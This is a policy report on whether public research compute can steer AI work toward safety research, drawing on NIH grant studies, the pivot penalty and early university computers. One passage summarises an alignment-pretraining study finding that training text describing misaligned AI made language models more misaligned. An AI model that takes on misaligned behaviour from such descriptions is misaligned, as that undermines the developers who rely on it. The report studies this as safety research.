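# Can Public Research Infrastructure Steer AI Toward Safety Research?

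## What public research infrastructure is and what steering means

Public research infrastructure means facilities and services that a government pays for and many researchers share, such as telescopes and particle accelerators. In artificial intelligence (AI), the equivalents are supercomputers, data centres, and AI models that a public body runs for outside scientists to experiment on. Governments were funding supercomputers long before the present wave of AI. *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study of public computing programmes (Davies and Vipra, 2025), reports that US defence money paid for most of the first supercomputers, and that the Department of Energy's laboratories used later ones to model the climate and simulate nuclear weapons.

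A newer idea is to use this infrastructure to increase research on making AI safe. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* argues that AI companies could afford to make their systems explainable but put products first, while universities have the right incentives but too few chips. On this argument, giving universities more chips should lead to more of this research.

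Steering means causing researchers to study different topics from those they would otherwise have studied. A government that hands out computing time can always point to research that used it, but this doesn't show that the government changed what researchers studied.

### Compute, training and inference

AI researchers use "compute" to mean computing power, including the chips, the software that drives them, and the buildings, cables, cooling and electricity that support them. The most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for video games but which also suit the many simultaneous calculations that AI needs. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

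A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to find good values. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Nagar and Eaves explain in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025) that more compute in training has historically produced more capable models, and that more compute during inference helps them with hard problems in mathematics and programming.

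Safety researchers may need to run existing models or train new ones. A researcher studying what happens inside a model only has to run it, provided that the developer has published its parameters (which makes it an open-weight model) or an institution hosts it in a way that lets outsiders examine its internals. Studying how training produces an unwanted behavior requires training models, usually several for comparison, which can cost far more.

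Chips are too expensive for universities to buy or rent enough of them to work at the scale of the leading companies. Davies and Vipra add that this gap draws researchers from universities to those companies, which weakens independent scrutiny. The usual remedy is public compute, which is computing power that government owns, rents or brokers and gives to researchers free or below cost. Examples include the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource. Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes NAIRR's new operations centre. "Allocation" means both the computing time that such a programme grants to one project and the process for deciding it.

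### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research aims to improve what AI systems can do, while safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides safety research into alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a trained model), and testing and evaluation (which includes checking models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour).

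Public machines can serve both safety and capabilities projects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is an example of safety research. The researchers suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly because so much of their training text describes AI misbehaving, so they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, and a weaker form of the effect remained after the further training that developers usually apply. Huawei's Pangu models are an example of capabilities work. Nagar and Eaves report that Huawei trained some of them on the supercomputers of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-run institution in Shenzhen.

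Both projects consist of training language models on chosen text, and an official who saw only the computing logs would have trouble telling them apart. This difficulty became pressing in November 2026, when several authors tried to define capabilities work precisely enough to limit how much of it AI companies do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any use of compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and their central examples include generating and filtering training data. Classifying an experiment like the one by Tice and colleagues would therefore require judging its effects. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what advances capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities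 work than fail to count work that does advance capabilities.

That bias makes sense for a rule that restricts companies. An agency that gives out computing time for safety research faces the opposite pressure, since applicants benefit from a broad definition of safety and the agency benefits from being able to report many safety projects.

### The tools a government has

Davies and Vipra sort public compute by how governments supply it: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller regional facilities, and vouchers for commercial providers. The conditions researchers must meet to qualify matter more for steering. On that basis, governments have four tools.

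A targeted grant is money that a funder offers only for proposals on a topic it has chosen. Unlike computing time, it can pay for salaries and students as well as machines.

General computing time is open to scientists on any topic and isn't designed to favor one. Reviewers choose among applicants on merit or readiness. The mix of topics shifts only if researchers in one field lack compute more than others do, or are better at using it.

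Governments can also reserve computing time for a topic. One call from the NAIRR Pilot, the trial version of the US resource, asked for projects on safe and trustworthy AI and used fit with that theme as a selection criterion, but allowed other subjects as a second priority. The Center for AI Safety, a charity, reserves computing time more strictly. According to its *Compute Cluster*, it lends 80 A100 GPUs, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, to safety researchers free of charge.

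The last tool is a hosted service built for one kind of research. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the US lets scientists study the calculations inside large models without holding a copy of the parameters. Its director, David Bau, has urged the US government to fund it steadily and to build computing reserved for interpretability. When the US resource was still a plan, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made a related proposal that researchers be able to use their allocation to query existing large models through an interface with guards against misuse. A service for looking inside models is much less useful for building a stronger one than GPU time, which can be used to train any model, so a review panel needs to do less screening of projects. The service also saves newcomers months of setup.

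Governments can also steer AI toward safety research by means other than infrastructure. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that federal buyers should favour interpretable systems, which works through demand for products.

### Amount, share and relative pace

The standard economic case for public compute is that researchers produce too little knowledge without support. Knowledge is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others, so its producers capture little of its value. Nagar and Eaves apply this reasoning to compute. The argument justifies more research in general but gives no reason to prefer safety research.

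Steering means changing the direction of research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) ties the choice between safety and capabilities to philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. A programme can increase the amount of research but fail to change its direction, and advocates often conflate the two.

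This report distinguishes three outcomes: the amount of safety research, measured in papers, people or GPU-hours; its share of all AI research; and its relative pace, meaning how fast safety knowledge grows compared with capabilities. Suppose one country's AI researchers expand their work over two years as follows, with every unit of compute going to either safety or capabilities.

| | Start | Two years later |
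|---|---|---|
| Safety compute (units) | 50 | 120 |
| Capabilities compute (units) | 950 | 3,880 |
| Total (units) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety share | 5% | 3% |

A minister could truthfully announce that safety research had more than doubled, even though its share of the total had fallen by two-fifths.

These growth rates are, if anything, slow. The AI company Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If its research compute also grew fourfold, safety compute could double in a year and its share would still fall by half.

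The table cannot show relative pace, which depends on how knowledge responds to compute. In Gan's numerical scenario, the speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, other things equal. Capabilities compute in the table grows 4.1 times, so capabilities research would run about twice as fast. Safety compute grows 2.4 times. If safety research follows the same rule, it runs about 1.5 times as fast as before, a smaller increase than for capabilities research. If its speed rises in proportion to compute, it runs 2.4 times as fast, a larger increase than for capabilities research despite safety's smaller share of compute. In his own model, Gan assumes, more pessimistically, that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount, so a drop from 5 to 3 per cent would slow safety research even though its compute grew. Nobody knows which assumption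 is right, and Gan points out that no one has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Of the three outcomes, relative pace matters most to people worried about AI risk and is the hardest to observe.

### Five conditions for a steering claim

The claim that a programme steered research toward safety combines five claims: researchers responded to the programme, their work would not have happened without it, the work was not old research under a new name, a lack of compute was holding the field back, and capabilities research did not benefit just as much.

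Researchers' response to an offer depends partly on switching cost, which is what a researcher loses by moving to an unfamiliar topic, such as the use of existing skills, collaborators, reputation, and perhaps a year of publications. An offer worth less than that won't persuade a researcher to switch. It may still change the mix of research by letting people already in safety do more, or by attracting doctoral students before they have settled on a topic.

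Additionality is the part of funded work that would not have happened without the funding. If a programme gives safety teams 100,000 GPU-hours, and they would otherwise have got 70,000 through their own grants or a charity, the programme has added 30,000, plus whatever the teams do with the money they saved, although its annual report will list the full 100,000.

Relabelling means describing unchanged work in the funder's preferred words. The NAIRR Pilot's call on safe and trustworthy AI included making models more accurate and reliable, which many computer scientists were already trying to do. Westover and Sheffield want their definition to hold up against companies that reframe their activities to avoid an unwelcome label. Professors who want free GPU-hours likewise have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

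Compute must also be the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits a field's output. Research needs both people to come up with ideas and compute to test them, as Tadepalli notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In Tadepalli's formula for progress in AI software, output is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, so doubling compute with the same staff raises output by about 37 per cent. The formula describes AI companies and may fit university groups badly. If each safety researcher can use only a fixed quantity of compute, anything beyond that adds nothing until more researchers arrive. Expertise can run short as well. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that many researchers lack the skills to use large machines without help.

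Spillover is an effect of safety research on capabilities, or the reverse. For example, a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more closely may also make it a better product. Some spillover is tolerable, but a programme that speeds up safety and capabilities in the same proportion does not change their relative pace.

Not every condition applies to every outcome. Increasing the amount of safety research requires real, additional work, but nobody has to change topic and spillover is irrelevant. Increasing its share requires safety research to grow faster than other research. Only a claim about relative pace must also meet the spillover condition, and advocates of steering need that claim most.

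### What each kind of evidence can establish

Additionality and response depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no one observes directly. The best substitute is a natural experiment, which uses an accident of timing, place or rules to compare people who received something with similar people who did not. Such studies provide strong evidence of cause, but they are less reliable at detecting relabelling when they identify topics by the words in titles and abstracts. Most of the useful ones come from fields far from AI.

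Histories of earlier programmes lack a comparison group, but a historian with access to proposals and correspondence can sometimes identify relabelling or trace a spillover over decades. Counts of papers measure the amount and share of research on a topic, but do not show what caused either. Surveys of researchers are the most direct evidence of the main limit on their work, but respondents usually say they want a resource if it is free.

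A programme's records show who received what. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026) reports that the first official evaluation of the UK resource found 414 university projects, and that about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Neither figure shows what those users would have worked on without access. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to think early about a baseline, a record of how things stood beforehand. For steering, that would mean recording applicants' research topics before the first allocation.

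Estimates of scale compare the compute a government could plausibly supply with the compute the whole field uses. This comparison gives an upper bound on the direct effect of the extra compute, even if every condition held.

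## Studies of targeted grants and changes of topic

The best evidence on what it costs to change a scientist's topic comes from US biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of this research, awards project grants in two ways. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything that fits the agency's broad mission. In a request for applications (RFA), NIH staff describe the research they want, set money aside for it and convene a separate panel to review the proposals. The same scientists can enter either, so economists can estimate how much extra money it takes to draw them away from their usual subjects. Myers (2020) made this estimate in *The Elasticity of Science* and concluded that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of expected funding.

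### How topics get into the calls

The comparison works only if the NIH isn't issuing calls on topics that scientists were already taking up. Otherwise, many would apply whatever the money, and scientists would look easier to steer than they are. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives some evidence that this isn't happening. NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs largely to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, listed opening up neglected fields among their purposes. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), add that RFAs do not appear to target "hot" topics in the data. The remaining bias may make scientists look harder to steer than they are. If they avoid a neglected field because they find it dull or unpromising, the estimated cost of switching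 includes their dislike of the topic and is too high.

Politicians also influence the calls. The annual bills that fund the NIH regularly include "soft earmarks", which are requests from members of Congress for research on particular subjects. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015), which Myers cites, found that the diseases Congress names often become the subject of grants awarded through RFAs. Hegde and Sampat traced many of these requests to lobbying by disease groups. That lobbying tended to be stronger for diseases that cause more harm and offer better scientific prospects, so it did not simply direct money to the best-organised patients.

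Congressional pressure on scientists is diluted because NIH staff rarely write a call around a single topic. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress mentioned the virus in the spending bill, and NIH requested a Zika vaccine as part of a call that covered countermeasures against many bacteria and viruses. The NAIRR Pilot's call on safe and trustworthy AI was similarly broad. If a legislature asks for alignment research, the resulting call may also allow researchers to propose work on other topics.

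### How far a scientist is from a call

Myers needed a number for the distance between what a scientist already does and what an RFA asks for. He took it from the algorithm that suggests related articles on PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. The algorithm gives each topic in a document a weight:

weight of topic j in document x = λ × √(1/f)

Here λ rises with the number of times the topic occurs in the document, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. To compare two documents, the algorithm multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the products. Two documents score as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare terms, so sharing the name of an obscure virus adds much more to the score than sharing the word "cell". The algorithm's designers tuned λ so that the scores matched human judgments of relatedness.

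Myers scored how closely scientists' earlier publications matched the objectives of each RFA and the proposals they later submitted. He expressed the results in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically fall from their average.

One of his examples illustrates the unit with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project in the NIH data would be about as close to that work as testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer than average would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. All of these projects are in virology, and most outsiders would say that the scientist had stayed in the same field.

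The score depends on vocabulary, so researchers who relabel their work can appear to have changed topic. Myers later found that winners' publications also shifted, which makes this less of a worry because winners don't have to keep using a funder's language once the grant has started.

### Who applies, and for how much

About 140,000 scientists could in principle have applied to the RFAs that Myers studied. He paired scientists with RFAs, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and asked what predicted whether the scientist in each pair applied. The scientist applied in roughly one pair in 1,800.

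In his model, a scientist weighs the expected gain from entering against the cost. The gain depends on the purse (the total money set aside for the call) and the number of rivals competing for it. The cost depends on how far the call lies from the scientist's past work. A larger purse attracts more rivals, which makes it harder to estimate how strongly scientists respond to money. If they stay away because they expect many rivals, they will look indifferent to money even though they are judging their chances realistically.

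To handle this, Myers first predicted each scientist's probability of entering each call from the purse, the similarity score and the call's other features. For each scientist, he then added up everyone else's probabilities to get the number of rivals that a well-informed scientist would expect. Finally, he re-estimated the entry decision with expected rivals included. The method assumes that one scientist's closeness to a call affects other scientists only by making that scientist a more likely competitor.

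In one version of the model, a purse one standard deviation larger raised the probability of applying by 0.024 percentage points before Myers accounted for rivals and by 0.041 points afterwards. Both effects are sizeable next to an average probability of 0.055 per cent. But a call one standard deviation closer to the scientist's own work raised the probability by 0.175 points, more than four times as much as the larger purse did. The effect of closeness is concentrated among scientists whose work is most similar to the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) describes the effect of being in the most similar percentile as roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

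Myers used the ratio of these responses to calculate what he calls the elasticity of science, the percentage change in similarity that a 1 per cent change in expected funding can induce. In his slides he puts it at about 0.1, so a 10 per cent increase in expected funding would change similarity by about 1 per cent.

The dollar figure often quoted for this study comes from an early draft. In that draft's abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science*, moving a scientist by one standard deviation required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers's published 2020 abstract gives neither figure and describes switching costs only as large. The appendix to the published version keeps the fourfold increase but gives no dollar amount. The $1 million is about the right size for the period, since first-year awards in the appendix averaged about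 $399,000 including overheads, and quadrupling one would have added about $1.2 million.

The fourfold figure also fits the elasticity of 0.1. Quadrupling the money is a 300 per cent increase, which implies a shift of 30 per cent. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, described the one-standard-deviation move in the draft as a move to a field "30% less" similar.

The fourfold figure is an exchange rate that Myers inferred from the calls scientists entered and the ones they passed over. The NIH did not actually pay anyone four times the usual grant to study a different virus. The figure also describes a typical scientist, and an agency can fill a call without getting typical scientists to change topic. In the part of the data that Myers used to study productivity, a group of competing RFA applications contained about 25 proposals, of which about nine won. Out of 140,000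 people, an agency can usually find 25 whose work is already close to almost any topic. The first recruits therefore need little extra funding, but the amount rises as the agency wants more people and has to recruit those whose work is further from the topic. Myers limits his conclusions to the scale at which the NIH used RFAs in those years.

Comparing targeted and open competitions gives a second estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. If changing topic had no drawbacks, scientists would apply to whichever competition offered the better expected award, lowering the odds of winning there until the two were equally attractive. If targeted calls keep offering a better expected award, the extra must be compensating applicants for something. Myers reports that applications to targeted calls (RFAs) were more likely to win and that the awards were larger. First-year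 awards were about 9 per cent larger than open grants in the same research area and year, and about 22 per cent larger than open grants to the same scientist. RFA proposals were also less similar to the applicants' earlier work than open proposals were, so the calls did shift scientists' topics modestly, for a modest premium.

### What the redirected money bought

The premium for targeted work does not seem to have bought worse research. Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue them. This difference is not obvious from their earlier records, since the appendix shows that applicants in both channels had published about 17 papers as first or last author before the decision. Afterwards, the RFA applicants published 10.3 such papers on average and the open applicants 9.0. With all of Myers's statistical controls,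 winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals in which a scientist published by about 7 per cent.

RFA applicants were also less likely to be new investigators, at 20 per cent against 26 per cent in the open competitions. This weakens the case for using targeted grants to bring new people into a field. The calls disproportionately attracted established scientists, who had the most to lose by changing topic.

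Accounts differ on whether the change of direction lasted. ACSH, summarising the 2018 draft, said many scientists went back to their primary interests when the award ended. In his 2024 slides, Myers answers a plain "yes" to whether the change persisted and says RFAs caused significant changes in winners' trajectories. His later statement deserves more weight than a second-hand account of a draft. However, the appendix follows publications for only five years after the decision, and many of those years fall during or just after the grant.

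The terms of a grant may matter as well as its topic. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants with randomly varied features to a nationally representative sample of academics and asked how each would change their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants each made researchers less concerned with speed. Changing topic is a risk, so a short grant to an untenured researcher is probably a weak way to encourage it. That is a guess from stated intentions about risk in general, since the experiment was not designed to estimate the cost of getting researchers to change topic. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that capacity-building grants with built-in flexibility may let researchers move toward promising new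 work, though this flexibility gives the funder less say over what they work on.

Even when a grant moves a scientist to a new topic, the resulting knowledge may also be used elsewhere. Myers describes another natural experiment on NIH money, *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) by Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat. Reviewers score each NIH proposal, but the agency funds proposals by rank within their group. One of two equally good proposals can therefore win funding because it faced weaker rivals, and some research areas receive windfalls unrelated to their promise. Using these windfalls, the economists found that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. Half of the patents that extra NIH money generated concerned diseases other than the one it was meant for.

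This spillover is welcome to a funder who wants more useful medicine of any kind, but similar spillover in AI could be a problem for a funder who wants to change the relative pace of safety and capabilities research. The biomedical figure can't be used to estimate how large the spillover would be in AI.

### The cost to the scientist who moves

A scientist may decline a large sum to change topic out of attachment to the old one, but there is also evidence that changing topic harms the work, at least as other scientists judge it. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues compared how far each paper departed from its authors' earlier work with how well it did. According to Nature Asia's summary, their main analysis covered 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents granted from 1985 to 2015.

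For papers, they measured a pivot by the journals in the reference list. They treated a researcher's past references as a list of shares, one for each journal, did the same for the new paper, and calculated:

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they share no journals, so a pivot runs from 0 (the same mix of journals as before) to 1 (entirely new journals). Suppose a virologist's past references were 80 per cent to virology journals and 20 per cent to immunology journals. The references in a new paper are 20 per cent to virology, 20 per cent to immunology and 60 per cent to nutrition. If each subject counts as one journal, for simplicity, the pivot is about 0.63.

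Papers did worse the further researchers moved from their previous research. Papers that followed large pivots were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be "hits", which the study defined as papers in the top 5 per cent by citations. Patents followed a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) quotes the study's claim that the penalty applied "near universally across science".

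Scientists choose when to pivot, so it is hard to tell whether pivoting itself causes weaker papers. Someone whose line of work has stopped yielding results may be more likely both to change subject and to write weak papers. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee report, raises other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The referee also questions the choice to measure distance by journals rather than fields, and thinks the study under-explores the benefits of pivoting.

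The COVID-19 pandemic helps address the first of these doubts, because it gave successful researchers a reason to change topic that had nothing to do with the state of their careers. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that science shifted rapidly to the virus and that researchers in every field made large jumps. COVID-19 papers had unusually high impact overall because so many people wanted the information, but their impact still fell markedly the further the researchers had moved from their old subjects. Those who jumped furthest may still have differed from those who stayed close, but this result is hard to explain if pivoting is merely what failing scientists do.

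During the COVID-19 pandemic, very large numbers of scientists moved far from their previous topics without the quadrupling of grants that Myers's price implies. They had several new reasons to move at once, because the problem was urgent, readers and journals wanted the work, and many laboratories were shut anyway. A targeted grant changes only one of a scientist's reasons to move. If AI safety came to seem as pressing to computer scientists as the virus did to biologists, they might move with little financial inducement. A funder's money would then do more good by helping newcomers become competent than by attracting them.

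Newcomers are not always at a disadvantage. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when a star scientist dies early. Outsiders entered the field, drawing on a different body of earlier science, and their work was disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The prospect of challenging a leading figure had been enough to keep them away, and the stars had generally not blocked them by controlling money or journals. These entrants chose fields where they had something to add and an opening had just appeared, whereas the pivot penalty is an average over everyone who moved for any reason. A funder would want to attract such people, but a call that pays anyone who adopts the topic is an imprecise way to find them.

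Citations are an imperfect guide for a funder with a specific purpose. A competent but unoriginal test of whether a model can help make a weapon may be worth more to a government than a widely cited paper on something else. But a researcher's next job depends partly on citations, so losing them by changing topic is still part of the switching cost that a grant has to cover.

### Firms move topics too

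Industry can also draw academics toward particular topics. Xia (2024), in *How Does Industry Shape Academic Science?*, studied "million dollar plants", large facilities that US counties compete to attract. A trade magazine reports which county won each plant and which ones narrowly lost. Xia used publications from 1990 to 2020 to compare academics in the winning counties with similar academics in the runners-up. The study included only people who were there before the plant arrived. The runners-up had survived the same long selection process, so they fairly indicate what would have happened without the plant.

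After a plant came to an area, nearby academics wrote 19.7 per cent more papers relevant to its business and 12.7 per cent more that someone later commercialised. They published as many papers in total as before, and citations to their papers rose by about 5 per cent. The shift was smaller among academics further from the plant, and it happened only when the plant funded research or employed highly skilled people.

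Direct funding explains only part of this shift, which persisted when Xia left out every academic who collaborated with the plant's owner or received its funding. The shift began right after the announcement, which came on average two years before the plant itself. Only new plants had an effect, although expansions of existing plants also bring jobs and research money. The effect was strongest among scientists new to the plant's subjects. Xia attributes the shift to attention, arguing that academics noticed the new plant, expected that it might later offer resources or collaborations, and moved toward its subjects in advance.

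The two studies measure different decisions, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Myers's finding that scientists need a large incentive to change topic even slightly. A scientist who applies under an RFA must commit several years to a topic specified by NIH staff. An academic near a new plant can choose which of the plant's research topics to take up, add one paper on it and continue their other work. A fifth more papers on a topic may also be a small part of an academic's output if few of their earlier papers were relevant. Scientists seem to need little incentive to make small additions they choose themselves, and the lack of any loss in quality fits the pivot penalty, which is smallest when researchers stay close to their earlier work.

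Xia's study suggests both an obstacle and an advantage for public programmes in AI. The large AI companies are far richer and more visible than a typical plant, and academics who expect jobs, data or computing credits from them have a reason to work on what those companies want. A public programme that aims to raise the share of safety research therefore competes with this incentive, and some of its effect may only offset it. But if much of the response comes from expectations, a government that credibly promised ten years of support for safety research might lead academics to change topics before it had spent much. A pilot with an uncertain future would do less, even if it provided the same number of GPU-hours in its first year.

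### Whether switching is cheaper in AI

None of these studies concerns AI, and there are good reasons to think that estimates from biomedicine overstate what it would cost to get AI researchers to change topics. Part of the cost in biomedicine is equipment. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and a machine for one kind of experiment may be useless for another. A machine-learning researcher who turns to safety can usually keep the same chips, code and models. Tice and colleagues, for instance, used ordinary training methods and changed the training text.

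How far machine learning researchers must move from their current topics also depends on the kind of safety work. Designing tests of dangerous abilities is close to designing tests of coding ability. Interpretability requires more new techniques, but it is still a short step for a researcher who already studies how networks learn. More theoretical work on alignment may be as far from everyday machine learning as one branch of biology is from another.

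Myers's other explanations, however, are specialised knowledge, taste and the influence of colleagues, which don't depend on equipment. A researcher may find making models better at mathematics more interesting than safety research. Some disadvantages of changing topic may also be greater in AI than in medicine. The field moves so fast that six months spent learning a new literature is a long absence, and a reputation in capabilities research can be worth a great deal of money to an AI company.

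This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of what public compute could do. If a university group spends $500,000 a year on research and can expect an extra $100,000 worth of computing time for working on safety, its resources would rise by 20 per cent. At the NIH elasticity of 0.1, that increase would induce a shift of 2 per cent, about one-fifteenth of the move from one monkey vaccine to another. If machine-learning researchers are ten times as responsive, the shift would be 20 per cent, or two-thirds of that move. This calculation treats a dollar of computing time as equal to a dollar of grant money. Whether shared machines affect topics as much as grants do is a separate question.

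Easy switching would also have a drawback for a funder, because researchers who can easily move into safety research can also easily move out, and may do so when the allocation runs out. Myers makes a related point when he discusses a model from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). In the model, scientists divide their time between a technology that sells today and one that might sell later. They put too little effort into the second, partly because somebody else may have overtaken their improvement by the time demand arrives, even though society would still benefit from it as a stepping stone. Difficulty in switching fields counteracts this, because people who are stuck in an unfashionable field keep it alive until it is needed. By the same logic, researchers who found it hard to enter safety research are less likely to leave it.

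A short distance between topics also makes it easy to relabel existing work. A virologist can't easily present a dengue vaccine as a study of nutrition, whereas ordinary work on model accuracy already fitted the NAIRR Pilot's call. It would be hard to tell relabelling from a real change of topic with the tools in this section. Safety and capabilities papers cite many of the same conferences, so the journal-based measure of a pivot would show almost no change when a researcher moved from one to the other. A text-similarity score would respond to the new vocabulary whether or not the work had changed. Comparing expected awards is ambiguous too. A call reserved for safety would soon become as crowded as an open one if switching were free, according to Myers's theory, but the same would happen if everyone kept their old project and changed the title.

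A funder could still estimate an elasticity for AI to compare with the estimate of 0.1. It would need the earlier papers of everyone eligible for a safety call, including those who never applied, because Myers's estimate depends on data about non-applicants. It would also need to offer allocations of different sizes in otherwise similar calls, ideally choosing the sizes at random, and see whether the larger ones attracted applicants whose earlier work was further from the call's topic.

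To tell whether researchers changed topics or only reworded their descriptions, the funder could follow applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost, and have specialists classify their later papers without knowing who had won. The specialists would need to judge the papers by what each experiment measured, rather than by how it was described. Switching takes little support if many winners came from outside safety research, did safety work that the near-losers did not, and needed only a modest allocation to do it. If most winners were already safety researchers, the call has at best increased the amount of safety research. The follow-up should run for several years after the allocation ends, because researchers who can enter a field easily can also leave it easily. The recent growth in the number of people working on AI safety can't show whether switching takes little support, since many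 of them may have come for the reasons that drew biologists to COVID-19.

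## Studies of shared computers and data centres

When a funder opens a computer to scientists in every field, it changes what they study only by making some projects possible or much cheaper, not by paying anyone to abandon a topic. Economists have tested this effect with natural experiments and found that access to a shared facility usually changed the mix of research. The growth was mostly in questions that were hard to tackle without the tool, which may not be the questions the funder would have picked.

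### The first campus computers

Computers reached the main US research universities between 1951 and 1969, and similar universities often got theirs years apart. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) uses old surveys and archives to trace 2,200 installations at 184 universities, and links them to about 650,000 papers that academics there published between 1940 and 1970.

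Cost explains much of the difference in when universities got computers. The UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million today, so a university often had to wait for a donation or a special grant. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got one in May 1958 as a donation from the manufacturer. Academics at a university without a computer could do little to get access to one. Several universities could reach a computing centre in Los Angeles by telephone or post, but their staff had to travel there to debug a program.

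Many of these machines were public research infrastructure. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research across the sciences, paid for some of them on condition that the whole university could use them. About half of the installations were in shared computing centres.

Universities may have tended to get computers when they were expanding anyway, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore used a triple-difference design, which makes three comparisons in turn. They first sorted subfields by how much use each would have for a computer, based on the share of its papers from 1940 to 1944 that mentioned hand calculation, mechanical calculators or the older numerical methods. No university had a digital computer in those years, so a subfield's later success could not affect how they classified it. The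 invented figures below illustrate the remaining steps.

| Growth in papers over ten years | Calculation-heavy subfields | Other subfields | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a computer | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| University still without one | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

The first comparison, between the start and end of the decade, gives the four growth rates. The second, between the two kinds of subfield at the same university, removes the effect of anything that raised growth across the whole campus, such as a successful fundraising drive. The third, between universities, removes the effect of anything that favoured calculation-heavy subjects across the country, such as government spending on physics. In this example, the computer's effect is 20 minus 5, or 15 points.

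The real estimate for the physical sciences was also about 15 per cent, meaning that output in calculation-heavy subfields had risen by that much relative to other subfields ten years after a computer arrived. In the social sciences the figure was about 10 per cent. Results for the life and health sciences were inconclusive, partly because wartime calculation poorly predicted which of those subjects later took up computers. Citations per paper in the calculation-heavy physical sciences also rose by about 22 per cent relative to the rest.

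These figures are relative, so they could mean that other subjects shrank. To check, Aldighieri and Malpassi estimated the effect on each subfield separately, which is less reliable because it drops the comparison within universities. Papers rose by about 31 per cent in subfields that ranked near the top for wartime calculation and by about 17 per cent in those near the bottom. Computers seem to have raised output nearly everywhere, and the mix of subjects changed because some grew faster.

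After a computer arrived, the university's academics wrote more empirical papers, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The shares of simulation, theory and methods papers grew, although the estimate for theory was imprecise. Some of the growth in theory came in subjects like plasma physics, where researchers had written down the governing equations long before but could not solve them. Similarly, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to calculate weather forecasts in 1922, but nobody made this practical until Jule Charney and colleagues used a digital computer in 1950. Papers that used computers also tended to cite more work that other scientists had neglected for years.

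Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that a lack of computing power had held back research in these subjects until computers arrived. Scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate, which would explain why the gains took years rather than decades. Their findings are the best evidence that shared computing changes the direction of research, since a rival explanation would have to explain why the effects follow the pattern of wartime hand calculation.

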